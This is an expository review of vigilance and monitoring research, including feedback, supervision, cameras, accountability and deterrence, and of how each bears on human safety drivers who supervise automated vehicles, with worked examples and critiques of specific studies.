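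Only the group with detailed feedback responded significantly faster than the students who saw no feedback. Feedback had no significant effect on hits, false alarms, sensitivity or bias. Over the half-hour, hits increased, false alarms decreased and responses became faster. Because there was no vigilance decrement, the experiment could not show whether feedback prevents one. Diaz and Hancock suspect that the task was too easy to reveal differences in accuracy.

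The researchers conclude that feedback works because of the information it contains, with motivation playing a secondary part. The evidence for this is thin. The faces were supposed to motivate people, but students who saw them reported no more interest or effort than anyone else, so the experiment barely tested motivation. The group with detailed feedback was also not significantly faster than the group who saw "Saved", which the researchers included to test whether merely seeing words on the screen would help. They therefore cannot rule out that explanation.

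Information about speed may motivate people by giving them something to beat. This is the goal-setting hypothesis, which Edwin Locke and his colleagues proposed in 1968. In *Motivation in vigilance* (1973), Warm, Riechmann and Grasha tested its prediction that a demanding standard should help more than an easy one. They gave one group a demanding standard and another an easy one, and told people whether each response had met their standard. Feedback sped up detection, and the benefit continued after the feedback stopped, but the level of the standard made little difference. Participants may have set their own goals whatever the experimenters told them, so the result counts against this prediction more than against goal setting in general.

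Feedback can also make people faster or more cautious without improving their attention. *The effects of real-time performance feedback and performance emphasis* (Mensen, Dang and colleagues, 2021) used a task in which people press a key for common items and hold back for rare ones. Feedback alone had no effect. When it emphasised speed or accuracy, people traded one for the other. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* (Steinkrauss, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) found that brief visual feedback triggered by people's own response times made them respond more slowly. This could be useful where haste causes mistakes, but not in tasks that need a fast reaction, such as braking in a car.

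A larger experiment gives better evidence that feedback can slow the decline. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, 595 students did a common vigilance task with a ten-second break between blocks. In each break, 302 saw a summary of their performance in the previous block, and the other 293 waited. Feedback reduced the decline by an amount that depended on students' cognitive ability. Both groups had the breaks, so rest does not explain the difference.

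### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in how much people had to learn probably explain much of the conflict. Szalma's students had to distinguish unfamiliar shapes, and feedback improved their discrimination. Bergum and Lehr, whose trainees had to notice when a lamp failed to light, thought that learning played a trivial part in such simple tasks. A new safety driver may resemble the students when he is learning how late the car normally brakes for a red light. He already knows what a pedestrian looks like, so feedback on spotting pedestrians would add little to his knowledge of the signal, though it could still change his criterion or his attention.

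The amount of feedback also varied widely. The Army's trainees had 12 signals in an hour, so even those with full feedback saw an indicator light up only about once every five minutes. The students at the chemical plant had 60 signals in half an hour, and those with full feedback also got feedback on every false alarm. A safety driver who needs to take over once in three shifts would get far less feedback than the trainees did.

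Measurement may explain why one of the 2006 experiments found a gain in sensitivity and the other did not. If feedback brought false alarms close to zero in the predictive-power study, a real gain in sensitivity could have gone unmeasured. That study is therefore better evidence that feedback led to a stricter criterion than that it failed to improve sensitivity.

### Threat image projection

All of these experimenters knew when a signal had occurred because they had put it there, but most employers don't. If a safety driver fails to notice that the car has not detected a cyclist, and the cyclist swerves out of the way, there may be no collision, no takeover and no record that anything went wrong. The company would learn about the driver's needless takeovers but almost nothing about his misses, so if it gave him feedback, he would hear mainly that he takes over too much.

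Airports have a partial solution called threat image projection. While a screener examines passengers' bags, software occasionally adds the x-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The software then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial if he flagged the bag, or that he missed a threat if he let the bag through. The airport gets a record of hits and misses, and the screener gets practice with targets he might otherwise never see.

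The laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect a benefit, since bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped Wolfe's participants and artificial signals helped Reece's. But the benefit probably depends a good deal on how often the artificial threats appear. If an airport inserted them in one bag in 50, they would appear only as often as targets did in the condition where Wolfe's participants missed nearly half of them.

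Detection rates for the inserted images don't show how well screeners find real threats. A screener may learn to recognise the images in the software's library, or a flaw in how they blend into a bag. His score would then rise without him getting any better at finding real bombs, which are too rare for anyone to check whether he has improved.

Bergum and Lehr's experiment used false signals that people could tell were artificial. Sixty trainees watched the ring of lamps for two and a quarter hours. Forty of them also had to press the button whenever an indicator in the middle lit up, either six or 12 times an hour, and the other 20 had to switch off a loud tone six times an hour. The extra signals did not help them notice failed lamps. All three groups tended to detect slightly fewer failures than a control group of 20 who had no extra signals, though the differences were not significant.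 The trainees missed more and more failed lamps as the session went on, but their responses to the artificial signals declined little, so a supervisor who judged their alertness by those responses would have thought they were still watching well.

### Inserting faults into a test vehicle

A company could do something similar with safety drivers. A simulator would be the safest place to do it, and the company would know when every fault occurred and could give feedback at once. *Training for vigilance on the move* (Szalma, Daly and colleagues, 2018) reports that training with feedback improved vigilance among students and soldiers moving through a scene in a first-person video game. That task is closer to driving than watching a ring of lamps, although mistakes in a game can't injure anyone.

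The main doubt is whether the benefit would last on the road. A driver might well remember what a late-braking car looks like, but is less likely to keep a criterion learned in a simulator with a fault every few minutes, because he will soon find that real faults are much rarer. Haddara and Rahnev's participants lost their improved criterion as soon as they switched from letters to colours.

Inserting faults during road tests would avoid this problem but create others. A warning light or spoken prompt would be safe, but would only test whether the driver responds to such signals. To test whether he is watching how the car drives, the company would have to make it drive badly, for example by drifting towards the edge of its lane or braking late. The fault would have to look real and begin without a cue. It would also have to be mild enough for the car to correct automatically if the driver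 did nothing, which rules out most of the situations where his attention matters most.

The automatic correction would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose that companies inserted one fault per hour of driving across the 9 million miles that California's permit holders drove in a year. At 25 miles an hour, that is 360,000 faults. If drivers missed a tenth of them and the automatic correction failed once in 10,000 times (both rates are invented), about 3.6 faults a year would go uncorrected on public roads. Pedestrians and other drivers would bear part of that risk without having agreed to it. Companies could limit the faults to empty stretches of road or closed tracks, but drivers would soon learn where to expect them.

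Frequent tests would also change how the driver interprets a fault. If every disengagement reflected a real fault, then at Nuro's rate of one disengagement in about 26 hours, an hourly test would make roughly 26 of every 27 faults artificial. The driver might become readier to take over, as intended, but he might also come to expect the car to correct itself if he waits. He would sometimes take over because he suspected a test, and the company would have to separate those takeovers from ones that provide information about the software.

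A cheaper alternative is for reviewers to watch recordings of the road and the driver afterwards, as fleets do when they coach professional drivers, and look for misses. They would have to search uneventful stretches as well as takeovers, because a miss that harmed nobody may show up only in the footage. The reviewers would also be watching for rare events, so they would miss some too.

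## Being watched and being held answerable

A safety driver who knows that a reviewer will check the recording of his shift has a reason to stay alert, even if he never hears what the reviewer found. But different ways of being watched may have different effects. The presence of someone with no interest in how well the monitor is doing could raise his arousal (general bodily alertness) or distract him, but it gives him no new reason to try. An observer who judges the work does give him a reason, and may also change his response criterion, because the monitor will want to avoid whichever errors the observer notices.

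A camera can cover a whole shift, though it doesn't keep workers company. It should deter deliberate inattention more than daydreaming, which is hard to see on the recording. An employer can also tell workers that they will have to justify their performance to someone who can reward or punish them. Psychologists call this accountability. It might make workers check more carefully, or favor whichever error is easier to explain afterwards.

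### The Army supervision experiment

Supervision had a much larger effect on the trainees at Fort Bliss than money or feedback did. Bergum and Lehr had them watch the ring of lamps for 135 minutes, with 12 signals an hour (27 in all). They told the supervised trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would visit their booths from time to time, and each of these trainees had about four visits. The visitor came in when no signal was due, stayed until at least one had occurred, and pointed out any that the trainee missed.

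The supervised trainees detected more signals throughout the watch, and in the last of its five periods the gap was 46 percent. The published analysis of variance implies that over the whole watch they detected about ten more of the 27 signals than the unsupervised trainees. They also made only 0.36 times as many errors. Together these figures imply that unsupervised trainees missed roughly 60 percent of signals and supervised ones about 22 percent. It made no significant difference whether the visitor was the colonel or the sergeant, but with ten trainees each, only a large difference would have shown up. (Bergum and Lehr describe 20 supervised and 20 unsupervised trainees, although their analysis covers only 30 people.)

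Detections still declined in both groups. The gap between the groups seems to have widened during the watch, but the test of whether supervision slowed the decline was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08). The experiment is therefore good evidence that supervised trainees detected more signals, but weaker evidence that supervision reduced the vigilance decrement.

How the visits worked is less clear. They combined military authority with feedback on misses, and they interrupted a very dull task, as Mackworth's telephone calls had done. If each visit covered one or two signals, four visits covered between four and eight of the 27, too few to account for ten extra detections. So the trainees must also have done better when they were alone, perhaps because they didn't know when the next visit would come.

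The two groups also had different instructions. Experimenters told the unsupervised trainees that detecting signals was important, but also to make themselves comfortable and do anything they liked that didn't interfere with it. Some may have taken this as permission to relax, and Bergum and Lehr remark on how poorly this group performed. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect low effort by the unsupervised trainees.

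Bergum and Lehr report only correct detections, so a looser criterion could explain some of the gain. A trainee who didn't want a colonel to correct him for a miss had good reason to press the button when in doubt. But a looser criterion is unlikely to explain all of the gain. If unsupervised trainees pressed wrongly once or twice an hour, out of 14,400 lamps, supervised trainees would have needed about 50 false alarms an hour to raise detections from 40 to 78 percent without any change in sensitivity (d′) or attention. The calculation is rough because it depends on the exact shape of the signal and noise curves far from their peaks, but someone would probably have noticed that many false alarms.

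In a follow-up, pairs of trainees whom a master sergeant visited during a 150-minute watch detected the most signals. However, the differences between the four groups were not significant, and each group had a different combination of at least two measures (supervision, pairing and rest), so the experiment can't show what supervision added.

Bergum and Lehr think supervision works through threat. To support this, they compare errors under various conditions with those of each experiment's control group. The ratio was 0.69 for trainees who worked in pairs, 0.41 in a 1953 study by Fraser in which the experimenter sat in the room, and 0.36 for supervised trainees. They predicted this order, but the figures come from separate experiments with different tasks and controls, and the last two are too close to rank.

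### Company with and without evaluation

Klinger (1969), in *Feedback effects and social facilitation of vigilance performance*, tried to separate the effect of having company from the effect of being evaluated. He paid 48 male students to watch a flashing light for 50 minutes and press a switch whenever a flash was brighter than usual, which happened 20 times. Each student did this twice, a week apart, once alone and once beside another student with his own light. He could see his partner, but a screen hid the partner's light. Half of the students worked in a room where a buzzer sounded behind anyone who missed a signal, so members of a pair could hear each other's misses as well as their own. The other students had no way of knowing how they or their partners were doing.

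The table combines Klinger's averages for students who worked alone first and those who worked in pairs first.

| | Misses when alone (of 20) | Misses with a partner (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No buzzer | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Buzzer | 2.5 | 1.4 |

A partner who couldn't tell how well the other student was doing made almost no difference, but one who could tell reduced misses by more than 40 percent. Klinger concluded that another person's presence improves performance only if that person might evaluate it. The improvement was about the same in each third of the watch, so evaluation raised performance but didn't change how fast it declined.

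This conclusion goes a little beyond the data. The partner's effect was significant with the buzzer and not without it, but the difference between the two effects was not significant by the usual standard. Pairs with buzzers also heard more noise, because a miss by either student would sound one. The partner's buzzer gave a student no information about his own light, since the two lights had separate schedules, but it may have made him more alert. The buzzer also reduced misses by two among students who were alone, a larger drop than the partner added.

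Klinger argues that these students didn't just become readier to respond, because those who missed more signals also tended to make more false alarms (a correlation of 0.39). But the correlation compares different people, and some people are worse at the task and make more errors of both kinds. This would produce a positive correlation even if every student had become readier to respond. A better test would compare each student's false alarms when alone and with a partner.

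More recent experiments do report false alarms, and the main effect of an observer seems to be to reduce them. Claypoole and Szalma (2017), in *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance*, found that the presence of a supervisory figure reduced false alarms and response times. In *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, 132 people completed a 24-minute watch with an observer who evaluated them, an observer who was merely present, or no observer. Evaluation significantly reduced false alarms compared with being alone, and mere presence did not significantly improve performance, which agrees with Klinger.

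Working beside someone who is not there to evaluate may also help. Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload*, had 100 people do a 24-minute watch either alone or beside someone secretly working for the experimenters, who did the same task independently. People with a companion made fewer false alarms and found the work less demanding, though no less stressful. The companion had no official role in judging them, but people may compare themselves with someone doing the same job, or assume that the other person is making the comparison. If so, company and evaluation are less distinct than Klinger's design made them.

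Fewer false alarms could mean better discrimination or more caution about responding. Suppose the presence of an observer halves the false alarms of the monitor from the first section. His d′ has risen from 2.93 to 3.24 if his hit rate is still 0.90, but if his d′ hasn't changed, his hit rate has fallen to 0.83, a drop that a modest experiment might not detect. If supervisors only made drivers more cautious about responding, a company would see fewer needless takeovers and might not notice that drivers were also missing more hazards.

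In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed that the mere presence of others raises arousal, which strengthens a person's dominant response, the one they are most inclined to make. Platania and Moran (2001), in *Social Facilitation as a Function of the Mere Presence of Others*, found support for this in a task in which people had to tell stimuli apart. Participants with an audience made more dominant responses than those who were alone, even though the room was arranged so that they could not easily attend to the audience. When signals are rare, a monitor's dominant response is to do nothing. In theory, then, an audience could make a monitor less likely to respond to signals as well as to non-signals.

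Claypoole and Szalma found that people responded faster with a supervisor, which counts against this explanation. People who need more evidence before responding usually take longer, so a drop in both false alarms and response times looks more like better attention than greater caution. The large gain in detections at Fort Bliss also counts against this explanation, although the visitors there corrected the trainees' misses as well as watching them.

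An observer's remarks can matter too. In an experiment with 236 people, those who heard unsupportive remarks during the watch were more reluctant to report signals than those who heard supportive ones, but they performed better than those whose observer was merely present. A harsh supervisor may therefore get better performance overall while making staff more reluctant to respond, which is worrying in a job where the serious error is failing to act.

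Psychologists have not settled why observers affect performance. Seitchik et al. (2016) review theories based on mere presence and on evaluation, and conclude that researchers are no closer to isolating the process than they were a century ago. The question matters to employers because if observers affect performance through arousal, a passenger in the car might be enough, but if they do so through evaluation, the passenger has to be someone whose opinion matters to the driver.

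### Recording by a device

Few companies can put a supervisor in every car, but a camera costs little. Later experiments from the laboratory where Claypoole and Szalma worked found that electronic monitoring could also improve performance on a vigilance task. Contrary to the main theories of social facilitation, making the task harder did not change the effect of being watched.

Outside vigilance research, task difficulty and skill do seem to influence how being watched affects performance. In one laboratory experiment on data entry, skilled workers keyed more entries when they were monitored electronically, while unskilled workers keyed fewer. People who were not monitored or who belonged to close-knit groups felt the least stress. *Social Presence with Video and Application Sharing* describes two experiments in which people did worse on a reasoning task when someone observed them through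 a video link or a shared screen than when nobody did. They were about as aware of the observer with a shared screen as with two-way video, so people can feel watched without seeing the observer.

A camera might therefore affect a safety driver as very high stakes do, helping him to keep watching the road but hindering him when he has to work out why the car is hesitating at an unusual junction.

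Wider research on employees gives little reason to expect that monitoring generally improves performance. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves workers' performance, but found that it increases stress. Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was more transparent and less invasive. Another 2022 meta-analysis, by Siegel, König and Lazar, found essentially no average effect on performance and a slight increase in stress. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so they are not fully independent.

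Monitoring could still affect performance in some jobs even though its average effect across many jobs is about zero. It could help skilled workers and hinder unskilled ones, as in the data-entry experiment. Most of these jobs also involve steady output, such as calls answered or records typed, which the employer could count before installing any monitoring. A monitoring job produces almost no output to count, so a camera may give the employer the first direct evidence of whether a safety driver is looking at the road. The meta-analyses are a good reason to expect some stress, but they are weaker evidence about whether a camera would make the driver more attentive.

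### Answering for errors made with automation

A safety driver's job is more like a pilot's than a typist's, because safety drivers and pilots both supervise a machine that is usually right. They may show automation bias, using the machine's cues instead of looking and thinking for themselves. This bias produces omission errors, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the automation didn't point it out, and commission errors, in which a person follows the automation's advice even though better information contradicts it. A safety driver who fails to brake because the car hasn't reacted to a pedestrian makes an omission error.

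In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability would reduce these errors among pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots flew scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalysed the data, however, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. In an earlier report on two groups of participants, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also based their conclusions on whether people perceived themselves as accountable.

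An employer cannot assign a feeling of accountability. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more often, so the feeling may not be what causes the checking. The announcement may also have failed because professional pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. If so, it might have more effect on people who don't.

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students made fewer automation errors when told they would have to account for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors partly to a failure to take in contrary information and partly to a belief that the machine's judgement was better than the students' own.

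What people had to account for therefore seems to matter as much as whether they were held accountable at all. A company that questions its safety drivers only about how quickly they respond to prompts shouldn't expect them to watch the road more closely.

Accountability could also improve detection in a way that a bonus for hits might not. A pilot who compares the automation with another instrument has more evidence than one who doesn't, so his sensitivity to faults rises. A safety driver's gain from such checks depends on what he can check. He can look in the mirrors or compare the car's planned path with the road ahead, but when a pedestrian steps out, he may have neither another source of information nor the time to check one.

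In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins warns that most research on accountability concerns how people deal with one another, and questions whether it applies to work with machines. A later experiment, reported in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), suggests that some of it does. It studied 40 people who worked alongside an AI system rather than supervising it, and found that accountability made them share more. But sharing is deliberate, so the result is weak evidence about whether accountability reduces lapses.

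### Careful judgement and self-protection

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think harder. People think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and want to know how people reached their decision rather than merely how it turned out. People tend to go along with the audience if they already know what it wants to hear, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

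An ordinary employer fails several of these tests. Safety drivers can usually guess whether their manager would prefer fewer takeovers or more, and an explanation after an incident comes too late to change how they watched. Drivers can also avoid awkward questions without getting any better at noticing problems. Harmless misses leave little record, so the manager may ask only about takeovers, and the driver can avoid questions most easily by letting the car carry on. If the manager asks only about near-collisions, the driver can best avoid questions by taking over at the slightest doubt.

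Another problem with judging drivers by outcomes is that serious outcomes are rare. Suppose a driver must take control 75 times a year and one missed takeover in a thousand ends in a crash (both figures are invented). A driver who is inattentive a fifth of the time will miss about 15 takeovers a year through inattention and crash about once in 67 years. One who is inattentive a twentieth of the time will miss about four and crash about once in 270 years. In almost any year both will have a clean record, and a manager who looks only at crashes will think them equally good.

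Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest asking the driver about how he watched the road. A reviewer could pick stretches of recording at random, most of them uneventful, and ask him what he had been looking at and what he had expected the car to do. The driver wouldn't know which stretches the reviewer would choose, much as the trainees at Fort Bliss didn't know when the colonel would come. He would gain nothing by taking over unnecessarily or by avoiding a necessary takeover. But he might learn to keep his eyes on the road for the camera while his mind was elsewhere, and an interview hours later would be a poor way to detect this.

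## Cameras, coaching and punishment for professional drivers

An employer that films its drivers can also punish them for what the camera shows, with anything from a reprimand to dismissal. Punishment is supposed to work mainly by deterrence. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, describes deterrence in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of an offence against its drawbacks. The expected punishment is the probability of being punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment.

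Suppose a safety driver would lose his job if he looked at his phone and a crash followed. If he values the job at $50,000 and the chance of such a crash is one in a million per glance (all invented figures), the threat of dismissal adds 5 cents to the expected cost of each glance. If a camera instead catches one glance in 20, and he loses $20 of his bonus each time, the expected cost is $1 per glance, so the deterrent is 20 times larger even though the penalty is 2,500 times smaller.

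In this arithmetic, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. Criminologists have found that real offenders respond much more to the probability. The National Institute of Justice, summarising a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reports that even very harsh punishments deter poorly when people think they are unlikely to be caught. Nagin later refined the point in *Deterrence*, where he attributes deterrence to the certainty of being caught rather than the severity of what follows. If this holds for drivers, a camera with mild consequences should prevent more phone use than a rule that dismisses drivers after a crash. It may not hold fully, since a driver with a steady job has more to lose from a reprimand than many offenders do from an arrest.

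### Lapses and precautions

Unlike looking at a phone, a lapse of attention isn't a choice. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that drivers' minds tend to wander when the driving is monotonous. A driver who hasn't noticed his mind wandering can't weigh the consequences, so a larger penalty doesn't help him at that moment. The students in Robison's incentive experiment reported unintentional mind-wandering about five times as often as intentional mind-wandering. If safety drivers are similar, punishment can't directly prevent most of their inattention.

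A defender of punishment can reply that it affects what drivers do before a lapse. A driver who fears the consequences of a lapse can sleep properly before his shift, leave his phone in a bag, ask for a break, or tell his supervisor that he is too tired to drive. Some of these choices should reduce lapses.

Whether a driver takes a precaution depends on what it costs him. Suppose he loses a day's pay of $200 if he reports fatigue, while driving tired adds one in 100,000 to his chance of a crash that would cost him his $50,000 job. His expected loss from dismissal is then 50 cents, compared with the $200 he loses by reporting. He presumably also doesn't want to hurt anyone, which may matter far more to him than either sum. But the threat of dismissal gives him almost no additional reason to report fatigue, and the company could do much more by paying him for the shift he gives up.

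### Video monitoring at two trucking companies

In *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors* (2011), Hickman and Hanowski found that cameras and coaching reduced risky driving at two trucking companies. They give a fuller account in a Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration report, *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010). Each company fitted 50 trucks with a recorder that filmed the driver and the road. When a driver made a hard manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly, the recorder saved the eight seconds before it and the four seconds after. For the first four weeks, the recorder gave no feedback and managers could access the recordings only after a crash. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed whenever the recorder saved an event, and managers could watch the recordings and coach the drivers.

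Carrier A, a long-haul company, had 36 drivers in the final analysis, and its average rate of events fell by 38 percent. Carrier B, which made local deliveries, had 41 drivers, and its rate fell by 52 percent. Both results are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that monitoring can't make driving worse. With the usual two-sided test, the p-values would be about 0.09 and 0.07. There was also no control group, so something else that changed during those weeks may have caused the declines.

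The published counts and mileages show which behaviours changed. This table gives events per 10,000 miles.

| | Carrier A, before | Carrier A, during | Carrier B, before | Carrier B, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 1.99 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
| Driver not wearing a seat belt | 0.72 | 0.29 | 3.02 | 0.50 |
| Following too closely | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Not looking far ahead, or not scanning the road or a junction | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

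Most of the improvement in the overall rate came from seat-belt use. Drivers at Carrier A followed other vehicles too closely as often as before, and those at Carrier B did so more than twice as often. Failures to look ahead or scan, the study's closest measure of monitoring errors, tripled at Carrier B, though from only three in the first four weeks. Failures to check a blind spot at the same carrier fell from eight to one.

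Even the seat-belt result at Carrier B is doubtful, because drivers there blocked the camera that faced them. The recorders saved two events with a blocked camera in the first four weeks and 276 in the next 13 weeks. Analysts could still see the road in those recordings, but not whether the driver was wearing a belt or holding a phone. If the driver was unbelted in just over half of the 276 recordings, belt use didn't improve.

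The study also gives only weak evidence that coaching caused the fall in events. At Carrier A, events fell by 42 percent among the 13 drivers who reviewed a video with a manager and by 34 percent among the 23 who didn't. Only the first fall was significant, but the two are too similar to show that reviewing videos helped. Managers at Carrier B seldom reviewed videos with drivers and mostly sent messages to everyone, such as a reminder about the seat-belt policy.

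### Warning lights and supervisor coaching

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger trial with a control group. Between 2012 and 2014, the trial covered 315 vehicles at 20 sites run by two companies, one delivering goods to convenience stores and the other servicing oil and gas operations. After a baseline period, one group of sites got warning lights in the cab and then lights plus coaching. A second group got the same two treatments in the opposite order, and a third got neither. All feedback to individual drivers then stopped, but the cameras kept recording.

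The lights turned yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre, but supervisors received no information about them. In the coaching period, supervisors watched the more serious recordings and were supposed to meet privately that week with each driver involved. Their training encouraged them to be positive, like a sports coach going over a match with a player. Supervisors logged at least one session for 88 percent of the drivers who should have had one.

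Drivers learn to brake and turn more gently to avoid triggering the camera, but may keep using their phones. A fall in recordings can therefore exaggerate the improvement. To limit this, Bell and colleagues kept the trigger at one sensitive setting, randomly selected one recording per vehicle per day, and measured the share that showed seriously risky driving. They analysed seat belts separately.

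| Period | Risky driving, intervention sites | Risky driving, control sites | No seat belt, intervention sites | No seat belt, control sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5% | 12.6% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Lights only, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% | 19.4% | 40.1% |
| Lights and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% | 14.2% | 40.1% |
| After feedback stopped | 4.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 25.3% |

(The control figures for the two middle rows are the same because the published table combines those periods.)

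Lights alone did not reduce risky driving significantly more than giving drivers no individual feedback. Coaching with lights reduced it more than either. The control sites improved too, perhaps because every site displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' overall record.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. Bell and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.52 for coaching with lights against the control sites (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82), where 1 would mean that both groups had improved equally. But in the published counts, the odds of risky driving fell by 46 percent with coaching and by 24 percent at the control sites, which gives a ratio of 0.72. For the period after feedback stopped, the reported ratio is 0.27, while the ratio calculated from the counts is 0.51. The reported ratios are very close to the squares of the ones from the counts, as if the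 analysis had added the changes in the two intervention groups instead of averaging them. If so, the paper overstates the benefit, although the statistical significance of the results would be unchanged.

Risky driving stayed low at the intervention sites after the feedback ended. The table suggests that drivers there also kept nearly all of their improvement in seat-belt use. Bell and colleagues say that the advantage over the control sites was not maintained, but the gap seems to have narrowed because the control sites caught up. But the cameras were still running, so drivers at the intervention sites may have behaved well because they expected supervisors to start watching again.

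It is unknown whether coaching or fear of discipline made drivers safer. The researchers did not know how the companies rewarded safe driving or penalized unsafe driving, or what supervisors said in the private coaching sessions. Supervisors could also view the recordings during the coaching period, which they had agreed not to do in the other periods. Drivers may have improved because they learned something, wanted to avoid another awkward meeting, or knew their supervisors could now see them.

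The last explanation would help reconcile the two trials. In Bell's trial, lights alone did little when supervisors saw nothing. Hickman and Hanowski's uncoached drivers improved almost as much as the coached ones, and their managers could watch the recordings throughout. The explanation is also consistent with Nagin's account of deterrence and Klinger's experiment with the buzzer, but the trials differed in too many ways to show whether it is correct.

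Neither trial measured how well drivers noticed rare events. In the serious recordings that Bell's team analysed, the most common faults were unsafe stopping, missing seat belts, eating and similar distractions, and hand-held phones. Following too closely and failing to scan the road or check mirrors together made up 0.6 percent of the faults. A recorder triggered by hard manoeuvres will miss a driver who stares blankly at an empty road. The trials are therefore good evidence that supervision changes visible conduct, including some deliberate inattention, but they provide almost no evidence about lapses.

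Drivers may also improve only in the areas the company asks them to work on. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration report describes a 1969 experiment by Locke and Bryan in which people drove an instrumented car around a set course and received feedback on several aspects of their driving. They improved only on those for which the experimenters had set goals.

### Crashes with eyes on the hazard

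*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) shows why asking safety drivers to look at the road, and using a camera to make sure they do, may not be enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 people drove cars whose automation was highly reliable but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

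Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise didn't prevent these crashes either. With only 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent, but even 19 percent would be alarming.

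Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations: drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act. A driver supervising automation needs to act on a stationary car in the road only if the automation isn't going to avoid it. A driver who has watched the system handle everything for half an hour may wait for it to brake, and by the time he has strong evidence that it won't, he may be too late. Some of the 21 may instead have been looking without taking anything in, which a camera could not easily distinguish from waiting.

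Suppose the automation fails to handle one hazard in 1,000, but the driver believes it fails to handle one in 100,000. By the formula for the best response criterion, he will demand about a hundred times as much evidence as he should before intervening. Correcting the belief would make more sense than raising the penalty for a miss a hundredfold, though in these experiments telling drivers about the system's limits was not enough.

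Professional safety drivers should do better than the people on the test track because their job is to expect faults, but they also spend far longer than half an hour watching the software work correctly.

### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

Another weakness of reminders is that drivers learn how to make them stop. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, published two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both described in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

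In one of them, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. Its Autopilot system steered and controlled the speed while they supervised. At that time, Autopilot measured attention by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver didn't, it showed a visual reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and was unavailable for the rest of the trip.

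The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first reminder, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same person. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26 percent while escalations fell by 64 percent, because drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before the warnings escalated. As the month went on, they also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did things other than driving more often around the alerts.

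This system worked as a deterrent. Most drivers avoided the lockout because it was unpleasant and nearly certain to follow if they did nothing. But the easiest way to avoid it was to nudge the wheel every so often, which required very little attention to the road. About half of the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Tesla owners interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained about this too, and people who get warnings whatever they do may well stop taking them seriously.

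The other study followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with its Pilot Assist system for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Drivers who had the car before Volvo improved its attention reminders became more distracted over the month. Those who had the improved reminders did not, but they still spent more than 30 percent of the time doing something besides driving. The researchers couldn't say whether the new software made any difference. An earlier study of the same system, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

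None of these volunteers risked losing a job, and an eye-tracking camera is harder to get around than a steering-wheel sensor. Drivers who can avoid alerts only by looking at the road will at least see more of it. Victor's results suggest that they may still not be paying full attention, and gaze is an uncertain indicator of that. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) warns that the gaze patterns used to detect cognitive distraction may also vary with traffic and the use of driving automation.

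Errors of this kind would make punishment both unfair and ineffective. Suppose that a camera flags 70 percent of the moments when a driver's mind is elsewhere, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the moments when he is attentive. A driver whose mind is elsewhere a fifth of the time would be attentive in 36 percent of the moments it flags. If he cut his lapses to a twentieth of the time, that share would rise to 73 percent. He would have reduced his lapses by three quarters, but his flags would fall by only about 40 percent. (The rates are invented, but any detector with false alarms weakens the reward for better attention in this way.)

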